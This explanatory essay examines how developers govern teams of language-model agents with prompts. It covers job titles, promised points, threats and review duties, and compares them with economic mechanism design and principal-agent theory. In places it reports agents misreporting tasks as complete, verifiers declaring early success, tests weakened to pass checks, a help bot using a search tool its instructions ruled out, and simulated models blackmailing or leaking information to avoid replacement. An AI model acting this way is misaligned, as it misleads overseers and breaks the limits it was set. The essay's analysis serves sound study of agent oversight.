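# Folk mechanism design: roles, incentives and checks written into prompts for teams of language-model agents

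## Agent pipelines, prompts and mechanisms: the background

Folk mechanism design is a working name for a common way of governing teams of AI agents. Developers write job titles, points, penalties, rivalries and review duties into the agents' instructions, relying on intuition rather than a formal model of how the agents will respond. The name comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested people produce a desired result. Experiments are needed to show whether these devices change how a language model behaves, and understanding those experiments requires some terms from both economics and AI.

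### A writer, a reviewer and a coordinator

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The continuation depends on the text so far, the model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training), and some randomness. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with instructions and tools, so that it can act as well as answer. The model outputs a request to open a file or run a test, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and calls a system a "workflow" when code fixes the path in advance. The same prompting devices appear in both, so the wider definition above is more useful.

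Suppose a developer wants a function that converts dates between formats, and sets up three agents on the same model. The writer drafts the function. The reviewer reads the draft and accepts or rejects it. The coordinator takes the developer's request, starts the other two agents, returns a rejected draft to the writer with the reviewer's objections, and gives the developer the final version. This coordinator is an orchestrator, the agent or program that divides the work, starts the other agents and collects their results. The whole arrangement is a pipeline, in which the output of some agents becomes the input of others.

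All three agents share one set of weights, so any difference in behavior between the reviewer and the writer must come from the text each receives, the tools each has, or chance. The main text is the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task. Part of it may be a role prompt, which gives the agent a title, expertise, character or duty ("You are a senior reviewer with twenty years' experience").

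The system prompt, the task, the messages and the tool results all have to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can refer back to while generating more, which Anthropic's *Glossary* likens to a working memory. Each agent normally has its own window. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* defines such a system as one in which model instances have separate conversation contexts and code coordinates them. The reviewer therefore sees the draft but none of the writer's false starts, unless the coordinator passes them along. When the run ends, everything in the window is lost unless a program saves it and inserts it into a later window.

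### What a promised point is

The developer might then add a line to the reviewer's system prompt promising ten points for every genuine fault it finds. Unless some code keeps a tally and uses it, the line is only a stated incentive, a reward that exists only as words in a prompt. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and can affect the reviewer only as more text on which its next output depends.

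A reward in training works differently. In reinforcement learning, a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training adjusts $\theta$ so as to raise the expected return

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)],$$

where $\tau$ is a whole run of situations and actions and $R(\tau)$ is the reward it earned. The model need never read a word about the reward. The training program computes it and changes the weights, and the changed weights then shape everything the model does afterwards. With a promise in a prompt, $\theta$ stays fixed. The developer has only moved from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)$ to $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, C)$, where $q$ is the task and $C$ is the added text. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) draws the same line between a fixed model with varying input and a model whose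 weights move, and adds that an improvement which lives only in the context disappears when the context does.

The promise may still have an effect, because changing a prompt can change the output a great deal, as when a user asks for an answer in French. Models learn from human writing, in which people with something to gain often take more care, and developers then train them to follow instructions. The promise might therefore lead to a more careful review. It might also lead to longer lists of faults, some of them invented, or merely to a few sentences about how much the points matter.

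Two papers study how language models respond to numbers labelled "reward" in their context. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) argues that models can do reinforcement learning with no change to their weights, by reading their earlier attempts and the scores those attempts received. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores cause the improvement. A model that repeatedly attempted the same coding or simulated science task, with its past attempts and scores in view, did better than a model without that history. The improvement was almost the same when the researchers inverted the scores, replaced them with random ones, or removed them.

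A second experiment held the past attempts fixed and varied only the scores, across six models and 360 task-model pairs. In 14 pairs, true scores led to better results than inverted scores, random scores or no history. In 133, the history helped, but false scores did at least as well as true ones. In the other 213, the history did not help. A high score made a model slightly more likely to repeat an attempt, and a low score made it slightly less likely, but this shift was at most about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt.

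These scores were given for past work rather than promised for future work, and Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-range models, so the result is only indirect evidence about promised points. It does count against assuming that a reward written in a context will act like a reward in training just because both are called rewards.

### Mechanisms, formal and folk

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' messages or actions into outcomes and payoffs. *Introduction to mechanism design and implementation* (Maskin, 2019) uses the standard example of a parent dividing a cake between two children, Bob and Alice. The parent wants each child to think that he or she has at least half, but doesn't know how the pieces look to the children, and each child wants as much cake as possible. The parent therefore lets Bob cut and Alice choose. Bob expects Alice to take the larger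 piece, so he makes the two equal in his own eyes and is content with either. Alice takes the one she prefers.

Neither child has to care about fairness. The rule is incentive compatible, meaning that each participant does best for itself by behaving as the designer wants. This holds only if Bob wants cake and the rule actually determines which piece he gets. The second condition is easier to see with a penalty. *Can We Use Math to Design a Brighter Future?* (Maskin, 2024) gives the example of a tax of $100 on each ton of smoke, so that a factory emitting ten tons owes $1,000. If nobody collects the tax, it gives the factory no financial reason to emit less.

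The reviewer with its ten points is in an even weaker position, because it is unclear whether the prospect of earning points affects the model's choices. Game theory usually assumes that players act to maximize their expected payoff. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) keep this assumption in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, where they describe agents as players with strategies, payoffs and information. A developer can write a payoff into a prompt in one line, but needs evidence that the model's choices follow it.

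"Folk" here has the same sense as in "folk remedy". People pass these mechanisms around because they seem to work, and they may in fact work, but nobody has derived them from an account of how language models respond to them. The term is unrelated to the folk theorem of game theory, a family of results about repeated games. Roughly, the theorem is that patient enough players can sustain almost any feasible division of payoffs that leaves each of them at least as well off as they could guarantee alone. It got its name because game theorists knew the original result in the 1950s before anyone had published it.

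### Words, code and training

A developer can try to influence the reviewer's behavior through the wording of the prompt, rules enforced in code, or the model's training.

The first two often appear in the same file. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, includes a sample file that defines a code reviewer. The body of the file is a prompt telling the agent that it is a code reviewer and should give specific, actionable feedback. Above the prompt is a list of permitted tools, which can read or search files but not edit them. The reviewer therefore cannot rewrite the code with those tools, regardless of the wording of its prompt or replies. No similar restriction makes its feedback specific, so the developer relies on the model to follow the prompt. If the developer gave the agent an editing tool and added "do not edit files" to its prompt,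 code would no longer enforce that rule, and the developer would be relying on the model for that too.

An enforced check is a test, permission or gate that code applies regardless of what the agent says. In Claude Code, one form is the hook, a command that the program runs at a set point, for instance to format every file after an edit or to block changes to sensitive directories. Anthropic recommends hooks over prompt instructions for such rules because they "turn suggestions into app-level code". However, Anthropic also provides hooks in which a model decides whether a condition holds, so the result of those checks depends on the model's judgment.

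A check's reliability also depends on what it examines. *Building multi-agent systems* includes sample code in which a verifier agent must approve work before the program releases it. The verifier's prompt includes an instruction to run the complete test suite. The program reads the verdict from the verifier's response, releases the work on a pass, and gives up after three failed attempts. However, nothing in the sample code confirms that the verifier ran the full suite. If the program ran the tests itself and read the result, it would not have to rely on the verifier's report.

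Training has the broadest effect because it changes the model's weights, and so its behavior in every later context. Pipeline builders often can't train the model, though. The *Glossary* notes, for example, that the interface through which developers use Claude does not currently offer fine-tuning (further training on additional data), which leaves those developers with prompts and code. But how well prompts work depends heavily on earlier training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank sample outputs and the model is trained to produce outputs like those ranked higher, which can make it better at following instructions. How strictly a model reviews work when prompted to be strict depends partly on what that training rewarded.

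### What the agent does and what it says

An evaluation of any of these devices should determine whether it has a behavioral effect or changes only the agent's narration. A behavioral effect is a change in actions or results that an observer can measure without relying on the agent's own account. Narration is what the agent says about its role, motives, effort or checks, whether or not its actions match.

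Suppose the same reviewer judges 100 drafts, of which 20 are faulty and 80 are sound. The developer first tries a plain prompt, then one that tells the reviewer to be extremely strict. The invented figures below show three ways the change might turn out.

| Prompt and outcome | Faulty drafts rejected (of 20) | Sound drafts rejected (of 80) | What the reviewer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 4 | "I reviewed the draft." |
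| Strict, outcome A | 10 | 4 | "I applied the strictest standards." |
| Strict, outcome B | 16 | 4 | "I applied the strictest standards." |
| Strict, outcome C | 16 | 40 | "I applied the strictest standards." |

In outcome A, only the narration has changed. Outcome B is what the developer hoped for. In outcome C, the reviewer's behavior has also changed, and by a lot, but it now rejects half of the sound work. A developer who counted only the faults caught could not tell C from B. The reports are identical in all three outcomes, so the developer can't use them to tell which one occurred. A single run would not be enough either, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

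Real cases resemble each of these. Wording alone can change decisions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that switching four models that judge safety from a strict rubric to a lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts, depending on the model. At least 99% of the changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", as the new wording implied. This shows that the judges' threshold moved, but not that they became any better at telling safe from unsafe.

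Some models that review computer-chip designs behave in a way close to outcome C. Those in *RTLReviewBench* (2026) rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct designs. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests for the same weakness in models that check whether a cited technical standard is still in force. It pairs each outdated citation with the identical citation in an answer about an earlier date, when the citation was correct. In the pilot, one model flagged almost every old citation whatever date the answer was about, so it would have looked like an excellent reviewer if tested only on the outdated ones.

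Outcome A is harder to notice, because the developer often sees only the narration. Anthropic describes an "early victory problem" in which a verifier agent runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty AI researchers worked with agents that had access to email, chat and a command line. In several cases an agent reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed that it was not.

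Models' answers to questionnaires also match their behavior poorly. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), models' descriptions of their own traits pointed the same way as their behavior in roughly 45 to 57% of cases on most tasks, where chance would give 50%. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that self-descriptions barely tracked behavior even when the questions were designed for language models rather than people. On one trait close to helpfulness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of other language models but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same samples, so asking a second model to confirm the first one's account may not help much. The paper hypothesizes that later training favors sounding careful, so models describe themselves as careful however cautious they are. If so, a reviewer model that reports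 having been strict may have given the same answer under the plain prompt.

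## Roles, incentives and checks in published frameworks and reported practice

The writer, reviewer and coordinator in the date-conversion example form a small version of the agent teams that researchers began to publish in 2023. Two of the best-known early teams copied the job roles of a software company. More recent advice from Anthropic and from working developers puts less weight on job titles and more on the information and tools each agent has.

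### Simulated software companies

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework with five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality-assurance engineer. Each agent has a name, a profile, a goal and a list of constraints. The prompts also contain procedures that specify which agent produces each document and in what format.

Suppose a user asks in one line for a drawing program. The product manager writes a requirements document with user stories and a survey of competing products. The architect turns this into a list of files, data structures and interfaces. The project manager divides the work into tasks, the engineer writes the code, and the quality-assurance engineer writes tests for it. The agents exchange documents through a shared pool instead of chatting. Each agent picks up the documents relevant to its role and starts when it has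 everything it needs. The engineer also runs its code against tests that it wrote itself, and can use the resulting errors to revise the code up to three times.

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) organizes a similar company as a chain of two-agent conversations. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists the company's seven roles as chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer, designer and tester. In each conversation, one agent gives instructions and the other carries them out. For example, a reviewer points out faults and a programmer revises the code until two revisions leave it unchanged or ten rounds have passed. Before answering, the agent receiving instructions can ask for specifics, such as the exact name of a missing library. Only the agreed solution goes on to the next phase.

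Two other frameworks, AutoGen and CrewAI, are general toolkits with no fixed company built in. Microsoft's AutoGen treats a pipeline as a set of conversations. *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists three kinds: sequential chats, group chats, and chats inside other chats. CrewAI has three text fields for each agent: role, goal and backstory. The role is usually a job title, the goal states what the agent should achieve, and the backstory gives it an invented career or character. Developers who would never have thought of writing a backstory therefore see a field for one. Both toolkits reached a wide audience. *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?* (2025) counts them among the seven agent frameworks that came up most often on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

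### What happened when the roles came out

The MetaGPT and ChatDev papers both report tests of their systems with roles removed. For MetaGPT, Hong and colleagues used two programming tasks and four of the system's five roles. People graded each program from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless) and counted the manual corrections it needed.

| Roles present | Grade (1–4) | Corrections by hand | Cost |
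|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

The full team did far better than the lone engineer and cost about 50% more. But removing the architect also removes the file list, the interface design and the model call that produced them, so the engineer has less to work from, whatever the agents' titles are. Testing the titles alone would require keeping every document and deleting only the job names, and the published test has no such condition. Two tasks are also too few to read much into a half-point difference.

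Another result in the same paper suggests that the roles added little on short programming problems. MetaGPT running on GPT-4 solved 85.9% of the 164 problems in HumanEval at the first attempt. The paper compares this with OpenAI's figure of 67% for GPT-4 alone. Hong and colleagues also ran GPT-4 alone themselves, and report in an appendix that it averaged 72.4%, or 81.2% when a program extracted the code from its replies. Running and revising the code added 4.2 points to MetaGPT's score, so without that step it would have scored about 81.7%, almost the same as GPT-4 alone with code extraction. The comparison is rough, since the runs may have used different versions of GPT-4, and an architect has little to do when a problem needs only one short function.

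The ChatDev test comes closer to isolating the effect of the text. Qian and colleagues kept the phases and the conversations, and deleted only the roles from the agents' system prompts. The share of programs that compiled and ran fell from 88% to 58%, while the share without placeholder code fell only from 56% to 54%. An overall quality score, the product of these two measures and a measure of how closely the code matches the request, fell from 0.395 to 0.221. Stopping the agents from asking for specifics lowered the score less, to 0.309.

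However, the role text also contained working instructions. One programmer's role included a preference for graphical interfaces, and without that text the programmer wrote command-line programs. The reviewer's role described it as careful and told it to look for bugs, and without that text its feedback became vague. The test therefore shows that deleting a passage that includes working instructions does harm. It can't show whether the titles "programmer" or "reviewer" contributed anything, because no condition kept the instructions and removed only the title. The measures covered whether a program ran, had no gaps and resembled the request, but not whether it did what the user wanted.

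Comparisons between the two frameworks are even less conclusive, because each team found its own system better and they used different tasks and measures. Hong and colleagues gave MetaGPT an average grade of 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. Qian and colleagues found that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, against 41% of MetaGPT's. They also found that MetaGPT barely beat GPT-Engineer, a single agent, with a quality score of 0.152 against 0.142, while using four times as many tokens. All these figures come from 2023 models, which needed far more help with a small program than current models do.

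### Practice in 2025 and 2026

In *Building multi-agent systems*, Anthropic advises developers to start with one agent. It says several agents do better when material from one subtask would clutter the context for another, when subtasks can run in parallel, or when a single agent would have too many tools or conflicting instructions. Anthropic's own multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. It describes teams that spent months building elaborate multi-agent setups, then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt.

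Anthropic's guide advises against organizing agents like a simulated company. In one Anthropic experiment, agents with the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work. Each handover lost information. For example, the tester did not have the implementer's reasons for certain choices. Anthropic therefore recommends dividing work by the context it needs. The agent that builds a feature should also write its tests, while research on Asian markets and research on European markets can go to separate agents. The guide gives no figures for the experiment, so the result is a report from practice rather than a measurement. MetaGPT's structured documents were meant to solve the same problem of lost information, but Anthropic does not compare the two approaches.

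Anthropic's guidance still includes some roles. It makes an exception for verifiers, which can test a product without knowing its history. It also suggests separate agents when a single agent would have to switch between incompatible manners, such as being patient with customers and strict about code. The prompt for one of its sample agents begins with a title, "You are a CRM specialist" (customer relationship management), and then lists concrete duties. The agent gets only the eight to ten tools that those duties need. If such an agent does better than a generalist, the title, the duties and the shorter tool list are all possible causes.

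Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five ways to connect agents, each with its own weakness:

- Generator-verifier: the writer-and-reviewer arrangement. A verifier told only to check whether the work is good will approve whatever it gets.
- Orchestrator-subagent: an orchestrator gives each of the other agents a limited subtask. Details get lost on their way through the orchestrator.
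- Agent teams: workers take tasks from a shared queue and keep their context from one task to the next. Two of them may make incompatible changes to the same files.
- Message bus: agents subscribe to types of event, and a router delivers the matching messages. If the router drops or misclassifies an event, the system fails without any visible error.
- Shared state: agents read and write a common store with no coordinator. They may duplicate work, or go on responding to one another's notes until the budget runs out.

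Anthropic recommends starting with the orchestrator-subagent pattern for most uses. All five patterns specify which agent receives what information and when. None depends on a job title, a reward or a rivalry, although a developer could add any of these to the prompts.

*Building Multi-Agent Systems (Part 2)*, a blog post by a developer outside Anthropic, reports a similar change. As models improved, the developer moved from prescribing steps to supplying a goal and the right context. In one design, a "master" agent delegates to copies of itself. The copies have nearly the same tools and context and differ mainly in the task they receive, so their prompts need little description of a role.

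The same post contains an example of the limits of written rules. The author's team had a help bot on Slack, a workplace chat service, that was instructed to answer only from a set of documentation pages but also had a tool for searching the company's code. The bot used the tool to work out how an undocumented feature behaved and gave a user a correct workaround. The author found this impressive and "somewhat spooky". This is a single anecdote, but it shows that an agent can use a source its prompt rules out if its tools still give it access.

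Many production teams close that gap in code. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent could write reports on system failures for engineers but could not change the live system. Others worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment, until their output had passed rule-based checks. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation between agents, lists of allowed and forbidden tools similarly restrict the planner and research agents to reading, while the coder can also write.

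### How the wording spreads

Many developers copy roles and procedures instead of writing them. Developers can store a file that defines an agent, like the sample reviewer in Claude Code's manual, in a project's folder and share it with the project, and anyone can paste it into another project. Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, looked for such files in 2,853 repositories (project folders on the code-sharing site GitHub) that had some configuration for coding agents. Only 131, about 5%, defined extra agents. They had 450 definitions in total, with a median of two per repository.

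Skill files are much more common. A skill file describes a procedure for a type of task, such as preparing a software release, and does not have to give the agent a role. *GitSkills* (2026) recorded about 3.8 million skill files in 282,200 public repositories in July 2026, but only 1.9 million distinct texts, so about half of the files were exact copies of another.

System prompts also circulate. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) drew on a public collection of prompts from AI products that 65,900 GitHub users had starred (roughly, bookmarked). According to *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories* (2025), such collections usually don't identify who wrote each prompt. A line that worked for one person on one model can reach thousands of others this way, often without a record of the model, the task or any test of the prompt without that line.

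### Ten devices and their economic counterparts

The table below lists devices that developers write into such prompts, the intended effect of each, and the economic institution it resembles. Some wordings come from published prompts, and those with no source beside them are invented illustrations. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) studies an agent that finds files and code for other agents, and one of its prompts limits that agent to searching. *AOrchestra* (2026) includes a prompt that warns an agent what will happen if it runs out of steps.

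| Device | Example of wording | Effect the developer expects | Economic counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "You are a CRM specialist" (Anthropic) | Expert knowledge and habits | Professional license |
| Backstory | "You spent twenty years auditing banks." | A steady character and seasoned judgment | Employment history |
| Duty | "the librarian only LOCATES" (*Long Live the Librarian!*) | Focus, and no duplicated work | Job description |
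| Authority | "You may reject any draft." | Other agents act on its decisions | Decision rights within a firm |
| Points | "You earn ten points for each genuine fault." | A longer and harder search | Piece rate or bounty |
| Tip or threat | "I'll tip $200 for a correct answer." "your work is lost" (*AOrchestra*) | More care, or finishing on time | Bonus or penalty clause |
| Rival | "Another agent is checking this code. Find more than it does." | Effort from competition | Sales contest |
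| Reviewer | "careful reviewer for bug detection" (Qian and colleagues) | Errors caught before release | Audit |
| Referee | "Read both arguments and decide which is right." | An impartial end to disputes | Arbitration |
| Written definition of done | "Only mark as PASSED if ALL tests pass with no failures" (Anthropic) | No stopping early | Acceptance clause in a contract |

The devices differ in how much guidance they give the agent. Anthropic's definition of done specifies an action and a standard, so the agent can follow it even if titles and rewards have no effect. "You are a CRM specialist" leaves the model to work out what such a specialist would do differently. A promise of points gives even less guidance, unless it defines what earns them. "Ten points for each genuine fault" combines an incentive with an instruction to look for faults, and the instruction alone might produce the whole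 effect.

The warning in *AOrchestra* also differs from an invented threat, or an offer of $200 that normally nobody will pay, because it describes a real consequence. The agent has a limited number of steps, its prompt shows how many remain, and a run that uses them all without a final report counts as a timeout. The warning therefore gives the agent useful information about its situation.

Developers also combine devices, as in a bug hunt in which agents compete for points. The resulting pipeline is easy to describe in terms of firms and markets, although at first it resembles them only in wording. For example, an employer can learn something from a professional license because it is hard to get, whereas a developer can type any title into a prompt without effort.

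### How common the devices are

The best count covers written rules for coding agents. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had a main instruction file for agents, as did 59.6% of the 89 repositories with the most stars. An estimated 49.7% of the repositories with instructions had a rule about verifying work before declaring it done, which makes some form of the last device in the table one of the most common specific rules in these files. Some projects also forbade skipping, deleting or weakening tests, a known way of cheating on verification rules. This prohibition appeared in 4.9% of the files with rules on writing tests.

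Language models sorted the statements into subjects, and Zarzycki checked 60 statements by hand. The human and model labels agreed on the specific subject in only 32 to 37% of cases, so the 49.7% is a rough figure. The files also mostly address one unnamed coding agent, and the study did not examine how developers divide work within a pipeline.

About 81% of the repositories with instructions had at least one rule marked as mandatory, and 78% had at least one prohibition. But 74% of the individual directives had no stated reason, and only 11% of the repositories cited an incident or other evidence for any of them. An unexplained rule may still be based on experience, but another developer who copies it can't tell whether it is.

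Figures for roles are harder to find. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025), a study of prompts in real applications, treats profile, role and persona as a single component, so its counts combine bare titles with backstories and duties. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) analyzed 407 leaked or reconstructed system prompts from 62 companies and found mostly operational detail, with much less text about values or refusals. This fits the engineering reports' move towards context and tools, although operational text can also include duties and review steps.

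Teams commonly use models to review output in production. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 52% of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods used a model as a judge, and 74% relied on people. These model judges evaluate a system's output and are not necessarily reviewer agents inside a pipeline. The main results give no share for systems with several agents or role prompts.

The same study helps to explain why so much of this wording is untested. People wrote the prompts for 79% of the deployed systems in the survey, sometimes with a model's help, while only 9% used software that optimizes prompts automatically. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. These methods can show that one version of a product does better than another, but seldom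 which sentence made the difference. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that common published recommendations, such as keeping an instruction file under about 300 lines, also had not come from experiments that vary one feature at a time.

No published count of stated incentives has come to light. Zarzycki reports none for rewards or threats, and the main results from Pan and colleagues include none. Points, tips and rivalries may be common in private prompts, or they may be a few striking examples that people repeat.

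## What formal mechanism design requires and what a prompt supplies

Promising an agent ten points for each fault it finds resembles a piece rate, but a piece rate works only if the worker wants the money and the employer pays it. Mechanism design defines such conditions exactly, so we can check a prompt against them.

### Types, messages, outcomes and payoffs

In the standard model, described in Novikov's *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a designer sets the rules for several participants. Participant $i$ has private information $\theta_i$, called its type, such as what an item is worth to it. Each participant sends a message, such as a bid. An outcome function turns the messages into an outcome (who gets the item and who pays what), and each participant's payoff $u_i$ depends on that outcome and on its type. The designer does not know the types but wants the outcome to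 follow a rule $F(\theta)$ that depends on them, such as giving the item to whoever values it most.

In a direct mechanism, the message is simply a report of the type. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility requires that

$$u_i\big(F(r_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big) \le u_i\big(F(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)$$

for every participant, every true type $\theta_i$, every false report $r_i$ and every set of reports $\theta_{-i}$ from the others. In other words, honesty never pays less than a lie, whatever the others report. A participation constraint adds that nobody should do worse by taking part than by staying out: $u_i(F(\theta),\theta_i) \ge \bar{u}_i$, where $\bar{u}_i$ is the value of the participant's best alternative.

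The revelation principle, which economists worked out between 1973 and 1979, lets a designer consider only direct mechanisms. If a mechanism produces certain outcomes in equilibrium, some direct mechanism produces the same outcomes with honest reports. For example, in an auction where the winner pays its own bid, everyone bids below value. With three risk-neutral bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a common maximum, each bids two thirds of its value in equilibrium. A direct mechanism could ask for the values, take two thirds of each as the bid and run the same auction. Nobody would gain by understating a value, because the mechanism already reduces it to the equilibrium bid.

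The second-price auction, which William Vickrey analyzed in 1961, needs no such calculation. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The table shows the gain or loss for a bidder who values the item at $30 and doesn't know the others' bids.

| Its own bid | Highest rival bid $20 | Highest rival bid $27 | Highest rival bid $33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | +$10 | $0 | $0 |
| $30 (honest) | +$10 | +$3 | $0 |
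| $35 | +$10 | +$3 | −$3 |

The bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays. Bidding $35 instead of the true value of $30 changes the outcome only when the best rival bid is between those amounts, and then the bidder overpays. Bidding $25 changes the outcome only when the best rival bid is between $25 and $30, and then the bidder misses a chance to buy for less than its value. An honest bidder never loses money, so the participation constraint also holds if staying out is worth nothing.

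### Effort in a team

An auction draws out information, whereas moral hazard concerns effort that others cannot observe. Suppose a careful check takes one team member effort $c$ and brings the team a benefit $b$, measured in the same units and shared equally among $N$ members. The team gains whenever $b > c$, but a self-interested member makes the check only if $b/N > c$. With $b = 12$, $c = 5$ and four members, the checker receives 3 and loses 2 overall, although the team gains 7. A share above 5/12 would make the check worthwhile, but at most two of the four members can have a share that large. Bengt Holmström set out the general problem in 1982.

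*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested whether language models follow this condition. In a text game, an agent could answer its own question for 0.35 points or pay a fee $k$ to reveal a hazard in another agent's case. In the most controlled version, a script guaranteed that revealing the hazard made the team succeed. Success was worth one point in total, of which the agent received a share $\alpha$. Revealing the hazard therefore earned the agent more than answering its own question only when $\alpha > 0.35 + k$.

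GPT-5.6 Sol never revealed the hazard when doing so would lower its overall payoff by 0.05 points, and always did when it would gain 0.05. Nemotron-3 Ultra switched almost as sharply. Claude Fable 5 revealed the hazard in 97.9% of the cases where it lost points by doing so, although it ranked the payoffs correctly whenever it was tested on them. Its explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. In the full game, however, where both agents were live models, Fable 5 revealed the hazard in only 55.6% of cases when there was no fee and 5.6% when the fee was 0.15.

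The sharing condition predicts the behavior of some models very well but fails for others, and one model's behavior can change between two versions of the same game. Malenfant's agents also had a complete payoff rule and a short list of options, while a reviewer who is promised ten points has neither.

### What a prompted agent has instead

Economists normally take preferences as given and let the designer choose the rules, but a developer can write both. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*, had four models bid in second-price auctions and made some of them risk-seeking by describing a coin toss for which they would overpay. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average bid went from $0.50 below the item's value to $8.40 above it. Honest bidding is best in this auction whatever the bidder's attitude to risk, so the change should have had no effect. An incentive scheme that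 relies on stable preferences is unlikely to work well if another line in the same prompt can shift them this far.

Payoffs also have to reach the participant. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gives three conditions for a real incentive. The designer must be able to set it, and the agent must be able to observe it when deciding. It must depend on verified results rather than the agent's own report. It must also change what the agent can do or what it receives. A promise of ten points usually fails all three because the agent sees no balance, nobody verifies the faults, and the points cannot be exchanged for anything. In 240 runs with two models on 60 checkable tasks, Su found no detectable effect of incentive wording on success (p = 0.62). Changing the agents' actual resources raised success on the hardest type of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. That is weak evidence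 that agents respond to incentives, because extra computation alone could raise success.

A bidder in a second-price auction has reason to bid honestly only if the seller will charge the second price. A developer who writes a scoring rule into a prompt can ignore the score, rewrite the prompt between runs, or discard a run and start again. Code that automatically applies the consequence stated in the prompt can supply some of the commitment that the prompt lacks.

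Reputation can sometimes replace a contract if the participant expects good conduct now to bring gains later. In Su's model, an agent weights the value of future dealings by a factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and replacing the agent with a fresh copy sets $\delta$ to zero. Many pipelines do this on every run, so the agent has no future runs in which bad work could count against it, even if the prompt warns that it will. Saving a record only partly helps. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that an agent's view of its colleagues may change from one interaction to the next as the model reprocesses its notes.

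An agent in a pipeline runs whenever the orchestrator starts it. It may refuse a request, but it has no outside option to weigh against the promised reward. The participation constraint therefore doesn't limit the developer, and promising a larger reward won't attract a better agent.

An agent that receives no payoff is formally indifferent among its actions, so the theory can't predict what it will do without a rule for breaking ties. Novikov describes one common rule, the benevolence hypothesis, which assumes that a participant choosing among actions equally good for itself picks the one best for the designer. In most pipelines, this rule would have to explain everything the agent does.

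### Conflicting interests or missing information

Researchers disagree about whether that assumption is safe. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that it is not. In a principal-agent problem, one party delegates work to another that knows more about the work and may want something different. Here the orchestrator is the principal. It doesn't see everything in the other agents' context windows, it can't read their intentions from their weights, and monitoring them fully would defeat the purpose of delegating.

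This gap in knowledge can cause two problems. In adverse selection, the agent hides what it is before it gets the job, as when a seller conceals a used car's faults. In moral hazard, it hides what it does afterwards. Rauba and colleagues illustrate the standard remedy with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. The miner finds either $2,000 or $500 of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. Under a fixed wage, the miner shirks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

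The argument applies only if the agents' goals really differ from the orchestrator's. Rauba and colleagues point to simulations in which models blackmailed officials or leaked information when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. These simulations show that conflict is possible, but an agent reviewing a date-conversion function normally faces no such threat. Rauba and colleagues also answer the objection that models may not be rational by noting that developers train them to optimize an objective, but a payoff mentioned in a prompt is not that objective. They concede that it is unclear what a "contract" with a language model would be.

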